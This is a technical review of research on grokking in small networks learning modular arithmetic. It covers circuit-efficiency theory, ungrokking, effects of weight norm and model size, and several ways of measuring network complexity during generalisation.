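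*Grokking modular arithmetic* (Gromov, 2023) gave a formula for setting the weights of a simple network, a two-layer MLP whose units square their input, without training. Each hidden unit has one frequency *k* and three phases, which shift its waves along the number line. If the two input phases add up to the output phase, the waves reinforce one another at the right answer, while the unwanted terms largely cancel across many units. Training produced nearly the same weights, even without regularisation, in which case the parameter norms began to grow as test accuracy rose. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extended the formula to sums of more than two numbers, and trained networks again developed similar periodic weights.

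### What the algorithm shows about size

These solutions can be described with far fewer numbers than they have weights. In Gromov's formula, a hidden unit for addition modulo 97 has 291 weights, but one frequency and two phases determine them all. The transformer's map from its MLP units to the logits has 113 × 512 = 57,856 entries. Ten directions reproduce it almost exactly and take only 5,120 numbers to specify, because the waves come from a formula.

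But the transformer still has all roughly 226,000 of its weights after cleanup. Each wave is one item in the Fourier transform but fills 113 entries of a matrix, nearly all of them nonzero, so a network that uses few frequencies can still have many nonzero weights. When Nanda and colleagues replaced weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which favours weights of exactly zero, the network never grokked. They suspected that this penalty discourages the spread-out weights needed to represent the waves.

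The rule does not determine the number of frequencies either. McCracken et al. found that MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding use every available frequency, while adding an embedding or another layer reduces the number to a handful. They could not explain the change. He et al. found that, for a fixed number of hidden units, using all the frequencies maximises the gap between the right answer's score and the next highest. A network with fewer frequencies is therefore simpler in one respect, but it may use its hidden units less effectively.

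Changing the modulus gives indirect evidence about the size of the memorising solution. With modulus 53, where 30 per cent of the table is only about 840 pairs, the original weight decay never led to generalisation, but five times as much did. With modulus 401 and about 48,000 pairs, the network generalised immediately. Nanda and colleagues suggested that a small table is easy to memorise, so stronger weight decay is needed to favour the rule. This fits the earlier comparison of description lengths.

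Pearce and colleagues showed that a trained network can be much larger than the smallest one that works. A network given the circle in advance added perfectly modulo 67 with five hidden units and 20 parameters. Their network that was not given the circle had 3,216 weights in its two matrices and used the same algorithm at four frequencies. Even with weight decay, it did not generalise unless at least one of these matrices was trained as the product of two smaller ones. The combined matrices had few frequencies but high norms, so weight decay applied directly to them would have penalised the solution that generalises.

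## Why training leaves the memorising solution

A network keeps changing after it answers every training question correctly because the training loss depends on how far the right answer's logit is ahead of the others, while accuracy depends only on whether it is ahead. If the right answer leads each of 112 others by *s*, the loss is ln(1 + 112*e*^(−*s*)). Accuracy is perfect for any positive *s*, but the loss is about 0.005 at *s* = 10 and 0.0000002 at *s* = 20. The network can therefore always lower its loss a little by scaling up its logits, which ordinarily takes larger weights. Weight decay shrinks the weights, and training settles where the two effects balance.

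Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argued that this balance favours the rule over the stored answers. They treat the network as containing two circuits, parts that each carry out an identifiable computation. One memorises and the other generalises, and each produces logits for every candidate. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits for a given parameter norm. Equivalently, when two circuits are scaled so that their logits are equally large on average, the more efficient one has the smaller parameter norm, *P*.

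### A model with two circuits

Varma and colleagues built a small simulation to check that a difference in efficiency can produce grokking. In it, the generalising circuit is a fixed table that gives the right answer to every question. The memorising circuit is also a fixed table, but it gives right answers only to the training questions and wrong answers with high confidence to all others. Training adjusts only the circuits' strengths, *w*_G and *w*_M, which multiply their logits.

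Both circuits give the same logits on the training questions, so the training loss depends only on the total, *w*_G + *w*_M. Weight decay alone determines how the total divides. In a network of κ layers without biases, of the kind described earlier, multiplying every weight by *c* multiplies the outputs by *c*^κ. Raising a circuit's strength to *w* therefore multiplies its norm by *w*^(1/κ), and the penalty is

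(λ/2) [ *w*_G^(2/κ) *P*_G² + *w*_M^(2/κ) *P*_M² ],

where λ is now the strength of weight decay, not the learning coefficient.

The simulation used *P*_G = 1, *P*_M = 2 and κ = 1.2. Suppose the total strength is 9. The table shows the penalty, in units of λ/2, for three ways of dividing this strength, and the resulting logits on an unseen question.

| Generalising strength | Memorising strength | Penalty | Logit of right answer | Logit of memorising circuit's wrong answer |
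|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 156 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 0 | 38.9 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 36 | 8 | 1 |

Shifting strength from the memorising solution to the generalising one leaves the training loss unchanged and cuts the penalty by three quarters. It also corrects the model's answers to unseen questions.

The division with the lowest total penalty keeps a little memorising because each circuit's penalty grows faster than its strength, so the first unit of strength adds little penalty. Varma and colleagues proved that when κ is below 2, the best strengths are proportional to *P*^(−2κ/(2−κ)), which here gives the ratio of 8 to 1. When κ is 2 or more, all the strength goes to the most efficient circuit.

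This explains where training ends up. In the simulation, training memorises first because the two circuits have different starting values. Each circuit's strength is the product of two numbers, and each number grows at a rate proportional to the other. One number started at zero in both circuits. The other started at 1 in the memorising circuit and at 0.005 in the generalising one, so the generalising circuit grew 200 times more slowly at first. It became appreciable only around step 2,500 and then displaced the memorising circuit, while the total norm fell. When both circuits started with the same values, test loss fell together with training loss. When the generalising circuit was instead made the less efficient one, test loss never fell.

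The simulation shows that three conditions are enough for grokking: one circuit generalises and the other does not, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is slower to learn. The researchers built all three conditions into the simulation, so it does not show whether real networks meet them.

### The critical dataset size

The argument that the rule is more efficient depends on what happens as the training set grows. Suppose a network has settled after training on *D* examples and receives one more. If it already answers the new example correctly, its loss barely changes and it can keep the same weights. Otherwise, its weight norm has to increase to fit the new answer. A rule already gives the right answer to new examples, so its norm, *P*_G, stays constant as *D* grows, whereas a memorising circuit has to learn nearly every new example, so its norm, *P*_M, rises.

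With very few examples, memorising should be cheaper than computing the rule. The two costs are then equal at some intermediate number of examples, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size, *D*_crit. For a simple illustration, suppose each stored answer adds the same amount *m* to the squared norm. Then *P*_M² = *mD*, and setting this equal to *P*_G² gives

*D*_crit = *P*_G² / *m*.

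With four times as many examples, *P*_M is twice *P*_G, as in the simulation. With a quarter as many, the ratio of strengths reverses, and the memorising circuit is eight times as strong as the generalising one.

The strength of weight decay, λ, does not appear in this formula because it scales the penalty on both circuits by the same factor. Stronger weight decay should change how soon a network reaches its final state, but not which circuit dominates in that state.

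### Four predictions

Varma and colleagues tested the account on one-layer transformers learning addition modulo 113.

They first predicted that memorising more examples requires a larger parameter norm, while the norm required for the rule stays the same. They obtained networks that only memorise by training on random answers, which follow no rule. For networks that only generalise, they trained on large parts of the table and kept those in which the waves described in the previous section made up more than 95 per cent of the logits' norm. For logits of a given size, the memorising networks needed a larger parameter norm the more examples they had to store, while the generalising networks needed the same norm whatever the size of the training set. The norm also depended heavily on the random starting point, and the most efficient memorising networks needed a smaller norm than some generalising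 ones.

The next two predictions concern what the researchers named *ungrokking*. If a network has already learned the rule and training continues on fewer than *D*_crit examples, memorising becomes the more efficient solution, and the network should return to it. The researchers trained networks on the whole table and then continued on subsets of it, in one set of runs with between 390 and 1,494 examples. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. As predicted, final test accuracy dropped sharply once the subset shrank past a certain size, and that size was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. Ungrokking also occurred in many of nine further tasks on modular arithmetic and permutations, and in most of them the transition point again did not depend on weight decay.

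This is the most telling of the results because the network lost the rule even though the rule still gave the correct answer to every remaining training question. An explanation based only on fitting the training set cannot account for this, but one based on the weight norm each circuit needs can. The result also limits the claim about storage, because with few enough examples the memorising solution has the smaller norm.

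The last prediction, *semi-grokking*, was less firm. Near *D*_crit the two circuits are about equally efficient, so training might settle on either one or on a mixture. A mixture should produce a late rise to middling test accuracy. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly ended in this state, one with a test accuracy of 83 per cent. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs (passes through the training set) before generalising fully. A network trained on 1,532 examples reached about 55 per cent after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100 per cent as its norm suddenly dropped. The researchers suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the rule, perhaps one with different frequencies.

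### How far efficiency explains the outcome

The experiments give different values for *D*_crit depending on the network's starting weights. Networks that started from the rule ended at about 70 per cent test accuracy with 800 to 1,000 examples, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues therefore call the concept oversimplified. They also found that, on small training sets, networks starting from the rule finished with a lower training loss than those starting from random weights. Efficiency therefore determines which solution training favours, but training from random weights does not always reach that solution.

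All these values are well above the point where the rule and the memorised answers have equal description lengths. That point is about 73 answers, as calculated earlier, or about 163 if the rule must also specify the order of the numbers. A circuit's efficiency depends on its norm, so it can favour memorising even when the rule is the shorter program.

Nanda and colleagues' modulus-53 network generalised only under stronger weight decay, which fits the theory less well. If *D*_crit does not depend on weight decay, the stronger setting can only have made the network generalise sooner, and it would eventually have generalised under the original setting too. The original run does not rule this out, because it may have ended too early.

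The largest gap in this explanation is that networks can grok without weight decay, as in the best-known run of Power and colleagues. Without weight decay, nothing in the two-circuit model favours one circuit over the other. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself has a weaker effect in the same direction as weight decay. This would explain why grokking takes longer as weight decay gets weaker but still happens at zero. However, some networks generalise while their norm grows, which a later section discusses.

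A writer on an online forum had earlier proposed a mechanism that does not depend on weight norm. Each training example strengthens the circuits that help to answer it. If a circuit stores a single answer, only one example strengthens it, and updates for all the other examples gradually weaken it. A circuit that serves many examples lasts because they all strengthen it. On this view, gradient descent itself favours general circuits, and weight decay and random noise help by damaging narrow circuits more.

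The writer offered no experiments. The wearing-down cannot be essential, because the networks of Nanda and colleagues and of Varma and colleagues still grokked when every update used every training example. Reinforcement also fades as the answers become nearly certain, as a commenter on the post pointed out. The idea that a general circuit gathers support from more examples could still help explain how the rule grows without weight decay, but it needs its own test.

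### Large initial weights

Varma and colleagues assumed that the rule is slower to learn and did not explain why. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had attributed the delay to network weights that are too large when training begins.

*Omnigrok: Grokking Beyond Algorithmic Data* held the parameter norm fixed by rescaling the weights after every training step, and repeated this for many values of the norm. Plotted against the norm, the final training loss is L-shaped. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data, then flat and close to zero. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum at an intermediate norm *w*_c. Solutions with a norm above *w*_c fit the training set but generalise badly.

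A network that starts there, with norm *w*₀, quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training set. The training loss then hardly pushes on the weights any more, so weight decay shrinks the norm as *w*₀*e*^(−λ*t*). It reaches *w*_c after a time

*t* = ln(*w*₀/*w*_c) / λ.

If weight decay removes a ten-thousandth of every weight at each step, halving the norm takes about 6,900 steps. With weight decay a tenth as strong, it takes about 69,000. Weaker weight decay does not change the time needed to fit the training set, so it leaves a longer gap between fitting and generalising.

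Liu and colleagues checked this on a network trained to imitate another network of the same design from 100 examples. With initial weights half the usual size, it generalised quickly at every strength of weight decay. With initial weights twice the usual size, it never generalised without weight decay. A little weight decay made it grok, and more made it generalise sooner. The time it took to reach 95 per cent test accuracy was inversely proportional to the strength of weight decay, as the formula predicts.

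They then used the idea to produce grokking in tasks that do not normally show it. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, they cut the training set from 60,000 to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. The network fitted the images quickly, and its test accuracy improved much later. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with initial weights six times the usual size, fitted the training set within 100 steps and began to generalise around step 1,000, though less sharply. A similar change made test loss drop late in a network that predicts a property of molecules. This happened even without weight decay, so something else must have been reducing the effective size of the network's weights.

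Holding the weight norm at a small value almost eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task. Because the researchers set the norm themselves, this is better evidence that it plays a causal role than seeing it fall as the network generalises.

Arithmetic tasks show grokking even with ordinary initial weights. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents the numbers. While the representations are random, the later layers have to sort about *p*² separate cases for a modulus of *p*. Once the representations follow the order of the numbers, there are only about *p* cases, and a smaller norm is enough. The norm rises well above its initial value while the network memorises, and falls below it when the network generalises. An initial norm suitable for memorising is therefore too large for the rule. Varma and colleagues accept this account for images and text, but expect that something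 other than a large initial norm makes the rule slow to learn in arithmetic.

### A fast fit and a slow drift

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, turned the picture of a quick fit followed by slow shrinking into a theorem. They describe training as a continuous motion,

d**w**/d*t* = −∇*F*(**w**) − λ**w**,

in which **w** is the list of weights, *F* is the training loss, ∇*F* is its gradient and λ is small. In large networks, the weight settings that minimise *F* usually form a connected surface, not isolated points. The theorem describes two phases.

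1. At first weight decay makes almost no difference. The weights move as they would without it and arrive at a point on the surface.
2. After a time of order 1/λ, they drift along the surface in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. Any motion off the surface would raise the training loss, and its gradient pushes them back.

A network with two weights can show both phases. Suppose its only training example is fitted exactly when *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2, so that the loss is *F* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ − 2)², and the weights start at (3, 0). The loss depends only on their sum, which settles near 2 within a few units of time and leaves the weights close to (2.5, −0.5). Only weight decay changes the difference *w*₁ − *w*₂, which shrinks as 3*e*^(−λ*t*). With λ = 0.001, it halves every 693 units of time. The weights end up near (1, 1), the smallest pair that adds up to 2.

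Suppose the test is to compute *w*₁ − *w*₂. If the true weights are (1, 1), the right answer is 0, and the network's error falls from 3 to almost 0 long after it has fitted the training example. But if the true weights are (2, 0), the right answer is 2, and the drift doubles the error from 1 to 2. The theorem describes only how the weights move. Boursier and colleagues make clear that whether the drift improves test accuracy depends on whether the true solution has a small norm.

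In one experiment, a network had to fill in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 after seeing half its entries. It represented the matrix as the product of two smaller ones, and training penalised the squared weights of both. By time 1 the network fitted the visible entries, but its matrix had many large singular values. From about time 100 all but three of these shrank towards zero, and by time 10,000 the network had recovered the true matrix. The penalty favours low rank because its lowest value for a given product is proportional to the sum of the product's singular values. This may also explain why the network of Pearce and colleagues learned modular addition only when they trained at least one of its matrices as a product.

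The theorem does not cover modular addition. It assumes that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay, which holds when a network is trained to match numerical targets. In a classification task such as modular addition, once the network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the loss by enlarging its logits, so without weight decay the weights keep growing.

The timing also differs from the theory, in which the weights drift at a rate proportional to the weight decay λ and the time to generalise varies as λ^(−1). Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained 400 transformers on division modulo 113 at five strengths of weight decay. The time to generalise varied as λ^(−0.51), with a 95 per cent interval for the exponent from −0.56 to −0.47. Weight decay a tenth as strong therefore makes generalisation take about 3.2 times as long, rather than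 the ten times the theory predicts. They suggest that normalisation may be responsible, because their transformers rescale the signals to a standard size before each layer, so shrinking the weights does not simply shrink the outputs. In a simpler network, the exponent was −0.94 without normalisation and −0.45 with full normalisation. This supports the suggestion but does not show that normalisation causes the effect in the transformers.

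### Room to memorise and time to memorise

In the same work, Song and Ye varied the width of two-layer transformers that learned division modulo a prime *p* from half the table, and measured how much each network could store and how quickly.

For the first measurement, they trained small networks on questions and answers made of random symbols. Each answer counts for up to log₂(*p* + 2) bits, depending on how much probability the network assigns to the right one. They increased the number of examples until the total stopped rising, and took this maximum as the network's capacity. Capacity grew by about 0.785 bits per additional parameter, with an interval from 0.77 to 0.83. A later section compares this with the capacity of language models.

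For modulus 113, the training set has 6,328 answers. At log₂ 115 = 6.85 bits each, they come to about 43,300 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, a network needs about 55,000 parameters to store them all.

For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that reached nearly perfect training and test accuracy were slightly below this size. By this estimate they could not have stored all the answers one by one, so they must have found a more compact solution. This bears directly on the claim about storage because it concerns the number of parameters, not only their norm. But the margin is small, and 0.785 bits is what training achieved on random data, not a proven ceiling. The result also doesn't show that the learned rule is nearly as short as it could be. A network just below this size can still hold more than 80 times the 500 bits allowed earlier for modular addition, whose rule is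 of similar length.

Many somewhat larger networks had room for the list but did not memorise it first, so room to memorise is not enough to produce grokking. For modulus 149, the list needs about 102,000 parameters, yet four of ten networks with about 324,000 parameters generalised without any delay.

Song and Ye explain why training leaves the memorising solution by comparing two times, both measured in epochs. The *generalisation time* is how long a network takes to reach 99 per cent test accuracy on division. The *memorisation time* is how long it takes to reach 99 per cent training accuracy on an equally large set of random data. Random data are needed because they can only be memorised, whereas training accuracy on division can also rise as the network learns the rule.

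Memorisation time depends almost entirely on *f*, the size of the list as a fraction of the network's capacity. Across primes and network sizes it was close to

12.07 × exp(11.11*f*)

epochs, for values of *f* between 0.02 and 0.51. A network that the list fills to 40 per cent needs about 1,000 epochs. One ten times larger, filled to 4 per cent, needs about 19. Generalisation time also falls with size, but only in proportion to *P*^(−1.11), where *P* now stands for the number of parameters. A tenfold increase in size shortens it about thirteenfold, while memorisation becomes more than fifty times faster.

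Networks pass through three regimes as they get larger. The smallest learn neither the training set nor the rule. Larger ones generalise at once, because they learn the rule before they could have memorised the training set. Above the crossing point, the size at which memorising and learning the rule take equally long, memorising is faster and grokking appears. Across the ten primes from 97 to 139, the crossing point and the size at which grokking began had a rank correlation of 0.988. Grokking typically began at a size about 32 per cent below the crossing point, so the crossing point predicts the trend better than the exact size. It also predicted the onset better than capacity alone did.

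A model size counted as showing grokking if test accuracy lagged behind training accuracy in all ten runs, however briefly. Near the onset of grokking, the lag was very short. For modulus 113, at sizes between about 138,000 and 155,000 parameters, the shortest lag among the ten runs was two or three epochs, or about 26 to 39 steps. The theory thus concerns which of the two processes finishes first, and does little to explain why the delay can reach hundreds of thousands of steps in other experiments.

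### Tables too large for grokking

The memorisation and generalisation times also depend on the modulus, *p*. The list of answers grows roughly with the square of *p*, which slows memorisation, while the fitted generalisation time falls slightly. As a result, the range of network sizes in which memorising is faster narrows as *p* increases. Song and Ye fitted both times on the ten primes up to 139 and calculated that this range disappears when *p* is about 168, with an interval from 149 to 193. Above that value, no network should grok consistently, whatever its size.

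Song and Ye then trained networks on primes up to 199. The range narrowed as predicted, and at 193, 197 and 199 no size they tried produced a delay in all ten runs. Between 168 and 193 there were five exceptions, three at 173 and one each at 181 and 191. Requiring a delay in all ten runs also makes the boundary look sharper than it is. At 197, one size showed a delay of one or two epochs in eight of its ten runs. When they measured both times directly at six primes from 173 to 197, the curves still crossed, although under the fitted formulas they should not. The trend is well supported, but 168 is only a rough estimate.

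An experiment on the training fraction supports the explanation for the trend. At modulus 197, reducing the training set from half the table to 40 per cent restored consistent grokking across sets of five runs, starting at about 760,000 parameters. With 25 per cent of the table, it started at about 107,000. A smaller training set takes less time to memorise, so networks can finish memorising it before they learn the rule. The trend also fits the immediate generalisation that Nanda and colleagues saw at modulus 401.

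Together with the work on efficiency, this places grokking between a lower and an upper limit on the amount of training data. Below the critical dataset size, memorising requires a smaller norm than the rule does, and a network that has learned the rule can lose it. With very large training sets, the rule requires a much smaller norm than memorising, but the network learns it so early that it never passes through a memorising solution.

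## Measuring complexity while the network generalises

Small weights can still store a lot of information, so a falling parameter norm does not prove that a network takes fewer bits to store. Researchers have therefore tracked several other measures during training, including the network's compressed file size and the number of neurons that affect its answers.

### Compressed size

DeMoss and colleagues measured how small a file they could make from a network's weights at each stage of training. When they ran bzip2, an ordinary compression program, on the raw weights, the file size hardly changed throughout training, because random digits left over from initialisation and training do not compress. They therefore had to remove the unneeded detail before compressing the weights.

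1. Choose two settings, a share τ between 0 and 1 and a rounding step Δ.
2. Simplify each weight matrix. Sort its singular values from largest to smallest, and keep just enough of them to make up the share τ of their sum.
3. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
4. Compare the simplified network's loss with the original's, and reject it if the two differ by ε or more.
5. Otherwise, compress the rounded numbers with bzip2 and record the size of the file.

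A search program repeats these steps with new values of τ and Δ and keeps the smallest file. The second step can save a lot of space. For example, the matrix leading into the MLP layer has 128 × 512 = 65,536 entries. Keeping *k* singular values, each with an input and an output direction, takes about 640*k* numbers, so keeping ten takes about 6,400. Keeping more than 102 saves no space, so the procedure leaves the matrix unchanged.

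The main experiments used a generous tolerance, with ε set to 1. A network with an average loss of 1 typically gives the right answer a probability of about 37 per cent. The tolerance allows 1.44 extra bits per answer, or about 3,700 bits for the 2,554 training answers in the addition task. Under the minimum description length principle, this extra loss is worthwhile if it shortens the file by more than 3,700 bits. The pattern described below also appeared at other tolerances.

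DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, multiplication, subtraction and division modulo 113. On all four tasks, the compressed size of the regularised networks rose and then fell, peaking around the time they had fitted the training set. Without regularisation, the compressed size stayed high. The procedure compressed the networks 30 to 40 times better than bzip2 compressed the raw weights.

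The comparison between the two groups is weaker evidence than it looks, because the regularised networks had learned the rule but had also been pushed to become simpler throughout training. Either could explain their smaller files. Training networks with the same regularisation on only random answers would separate the two explanations. The timing within each regularised run is stronger evidence, since the file size fell just as the network generalised.

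Whether the fall in complexity shows up can depend on the compressor. When DeMoss and colleagues left out the second step and only rounded the weights, the files were about twice as large. The researchers still saw the rise and fall in their most heavily regularised networks, but not in the networks that learned addition and subtraction with weight decay alone. A flat curve may therefore be due to the compressor's limits, even if the network's complexity changed.

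The files were also large in absolute terms. The one-layer transformer has roughly 200,000 weights, which take up 6.4 million bits at 32 bits each. Dividing by 40 leaves 160,000 bits, while the list of training answers for addition takes only 17,400. By this rough count, the network was simpler after it had learned the rule than before, but its file was still about nine times as long as the list. This is why the bounds mentioned earlier are vacuous.

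### Effective rank

Effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of a matrix's singular values, followed a similar course in DeMoss and colleagues' experiments. It fell as the regularised networks generalised and stayed close to its maximum in the unregularised ones.

Two 128 × 128 matrices show what such a fall in effective rank can mean. The first has ten singular values of 1 and the rest are zero, so its effective rank is 10. In the second, the other 118 are 0.1 instead of zero. This raises the norm only from 3.16 to 3.34, but it raises the effective rank to 76. Weak noise spread over many directions can therefore give a matrix a high effective rank even when its main pattern is simple. A fall from 76 to 10 could mean that the network has replaced a complicated computation with a simple one. It could equally mean that weight decay has removed noise around a pattern that was already there,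 as in the cleanup phase that Nanda and colleagues described.

Changing the rank directly can provide stronger evidence than watching it fall. The entropy behind this measure, *H*, varies smoothly with the weights, so training can penalise it. DeMoss and colleagues added a spectral entropy penalty of 0.1 × *H* to the loss. If a low rank helps networks to generalise, the penalty should help them too. Networks trained with it grokked on all four tasks and ended with the lowest effective ranks and the smallest files.

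But the researchers always combined the penalty with weight decay and with random noise, which they added to every weight each time the network computed its outputs. The noise prevents the network from relying on the weights' finer digits, so rounding them away later does little harm. Weight decay alone was enough to produce grokking on the same tasks, so the experiment does not show that the penalty caused it. The small files are not independent evidence either, because the penalty pushes the network towards low rank, which the compressor exploits. Mehendale and Chopra tested cause more directly and found that imposing a simpler form on the matrices did not make grokking happen earlier.

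### Linear mapping number

Liu and colleagues' *Grokking as Compression* proposed measuring a network's complexity by counting the linear functions it uses to handle its inputs. In a network of ReLU units, which let only positive signals through, the output changes at a constant rate with the input as long as the same units stay active. When a unit switches on or off, the network moves to a different linear function.

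The linear mapping number extends this count to networks with smooth units, which have no sharp switching points. Liu and colleagues recorded the network's outputs at 21 evenly spaced points along the straight line from one sample to another. They scored each pair of samples by how well a straight line fits each output. A score of 1 means one linear function serves both samples. An output that rises and then falls symmetrically scores 0. The scores for all pairs form a matrix, and the linear mapping number is 2^*S*, where *S* is the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues in bits. If the samples fall into three equal groups, with scores of 1 inside each group and 0 between groups, the number is 3.

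They trained small networks on addition modulo 31, on combining permutations of four objects, and on XOR, which compares two five-digit binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits differ. In the addition run, the network had memorised its training set by step 200 and generalised by step 7,600. The linear mapping number fell steadily between those steps. On all three tasks, it was also nearly linearly related to the test loss, while the relation between parameter norm and test loss was complicated. The linear mapping number is therefore the better guide to how far generalisation has progressed, at least in these networks.

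On XOR, the number unexpectedly rose again from about 15 to 20 after the network had generalised, then fell again. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network was switching between two correct solutions. One treats the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) as a single case, which gives three cases for each of the five digits and fifteen in all. The other treats them separately, which gives four cases per digit and twenty in all. These totals fit the measured values well, but nobody examined the network's weights to confirm the explanation. If it is right, a network can temporarily become more complex without generalising any worse.

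The measure is informative only when it starts from the right layer. Liu and colleagues saw the steady fall when they started from the first hidden layer. When they started from the embedding or the second hidden layer, the number levelled off soon after memorisation. It is also low before training, because an untrained network is nearly linear, so a low value alone is not enough to conclude that the network has learned a simple rule.

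The linear mapping number describes the function a network computes and not the parameters that compute it, which is the larger problem for the claim about storage. A network with no nonlinear units always has a linear mapping number of 1, even if its weights are full of random digits. When the number falls, the network is treating its inputs more uniformly, but its compressed file may not get any shorter.

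### Active neurons

Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, used a more literal measure, the number of neurons a network needs to produce its answers. Their task resembled that of Pearce and colleagues. The network received strings of forty numbers, each 1 or −1, and had to give the product of three of them, with no indication of which three. It had 1,000 hidden neurons and trained with weight decay on 1,000 strings.

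To count the active neurons, the researchers ranked them by the size of their incoming weights and removed those with the smallest weights first. The count is the smallest number of neurons that can remain without changing any of the network's answers. It fell by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy jumped. In five runs, the networks ended with 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 active neurons.

The parameter norm alone would not have shown how this happened. Until shortly before the jump, the few neurons that later dominated had about the same average norm as the others. Their norm then grew rapidly while that of the rest slowly decayed, so the network became sparser partly because some of its weights grew. Merrill and colleagues also tested the surviving neurons alone at earlier points in training and found that they reproduced the whole network's answers only from the transition onwards. Largely different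 neurons dominated during memorisation, which supports the idea of two competing circuits.

The final counts match solutions that a person can write down. Eight neurons are enough if each one detects one of the 2³ = 8 possible combinations of three digits, and a variant needs only six. But a still smaller solution exists. If *X* is the sum of the three digits, then

1 + 2 max(0, *X* − 1) − max(0, *X* + 1) − max(0, −*X* − 1)

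is their product, and it takes four neurons, one of which is constant. For three 1s, *X* is 3 and the formula gives 1 + 4 − 4 = 1. For two 1s and a −1, *X* is 1 and it gives 1 − 2 = −1. None of the five networks found this solution, so training led to a small network but not to the smallest.

A count of neurons also ignores how precisely each weight must be stored, and it suits some tasks better than others. A few neurons can compute the product because it depends on only three digits. In modular addition, the waves that encode the rule are spread over many neurons, so removing neurons one by one would reveal much less.

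Merrill and colleagues also found that a network may learn part of the rule while it is still memorising. When they trained a transformer on addition, test accuracy rose above chance well before grokking, to match the share of test sums whose reversed form was in the training set. The network had apparently learned that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, so it could answer 5 + 3 if it had stored 3 + 5. On division, where order matters, test accuracy stayed near zero until the network grokked. So when complexity drops on addition, the network may not be starting from a pure table of answers.

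### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how many independent constraints a solution places on the parameters. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced it for neural networks in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, building on the work of the mathematician Sumio Watanabe. Take all the parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the solution's own. As ε shrinks, so does the volume *V* of this set, and in the simplest case

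*V*(ε) ∝ ε^λ.

From here on, λ stands for the local learning coefficient instead of weight decay. A low λ means the volume shrinks slowly, because many nearby settings work almost equally well.

A redundant parameter lowers the coefficient. Suppose a network has two weights, each between −1 and 1. If both matter, the loss might be *w*₁² + *w*₂², and the settings with loss within the tolerance ε form a disc of area πε. If the second weight is redundant, the loss might be *w*₁² alone, and those settings form a strip of area 4√ε. The table gives the number of bits needed to pick out each region from the square of all possible settings.

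| Tolerance ε | Both weights matter | One weight is redundant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.0 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 0.0001 | 13.6 bits | 6.6 bits |

Making the tolerance a hundred times smaller adds 6.6 bits for the disc and 3.3 for the strip. Each halving of the tolerance adds λ bits, so the coefficient λ is 1 for the disc and 1/2 for the strip. In general, *d* weights that all matter independently give λ = *d*/2, and redundancy reduces this value. Lau and colleagues also give the example of a loss of *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, where neither weight is wholly redundant. The coefficient is 1/4 because the loss is zero along both axes and rises very slowly away from one of them.

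Expressing every weight in different units multiplies the volume by the same constant at every tolerance, so the volume depends on the units but the exponent λ does not. Lau and colleagues proved more generally that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. The same λ appears in the code length that Urdshals and colleagues derived, which ties it to description length.

Learning can raise the coefficient as well as lower it. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes a small network that represents six features in two dimensions. When the network moves from a solution with five features to one with all six, three more parameters become fixed, so λ rises from 7 to 8.5, while the loss falls from 0.069 to 0.048.

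### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with thousands of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead disturb the trained weights at random and see how much the loss rises. With *n* training examples, their estimate is

λ̂ = *n*β (average loss nearby − loss at the solution), where β = 1/ln *n*.

The average covers settings drawn with probability proportional to exp(−*n*β*L*), where *L* is the loss, so settings with a low loss come up more often. In the example with one redundant weight, *L* = *w*₁², so the draws of *w*₁ follow a bell curve with variance 1/(2*n*β). The average loss is then also 1/(2*n*β), and multiplying it by *n*β gives 1/2. The redundant weight adds nothing to this result because changing it doesn't affect the loss.

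In practice, a program starts from the trained weights and takes thousands of small steps. Each step combines a move that lowers the loss on a random batch of examples, a slight pull back towards the starting point, and random noise. After an initial settling period, the program averages the loss over the remaining steps.

Lau and colleagues tested the method on linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which the true coefficients are known, and the estimates were accurate. For most other networks the true value is unknown, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates between similar networks instead of relying on any single figure. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) points out that the sampling takes many passes through the data to settle and that the pull towards the starting point is ad hoc.

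### The coefficient during grokking

Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob (2023), in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, made the comparison with random answers that the compression experiments lacked. They trained some networks on addition modulo *p* and others, of the same design, on *p*-by-*p* tables of random answers, which could only be memorised. The estimated learning coefficient grew in proportion to *p* for addition and roughly in proportion to *p*² for the random tables. For random tables of up to 25 rows, it was almost exactly the number of stored answers plus a constant.

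This is some of the clearest evidence that generalising knowledge is stored more compactly. The measured complexity of memorising grew with the number of answers, while the complexity of the rule grew much more slowly. However, the networks memorised well only when the tables were small, and the addition networks used mostly larger primes. The two ranges overlap only between 23 and 25, so the evidence comes mainly from the growth rates. The complexity estimates for addition were also about twice the theoretical minimum for a single circular representation.

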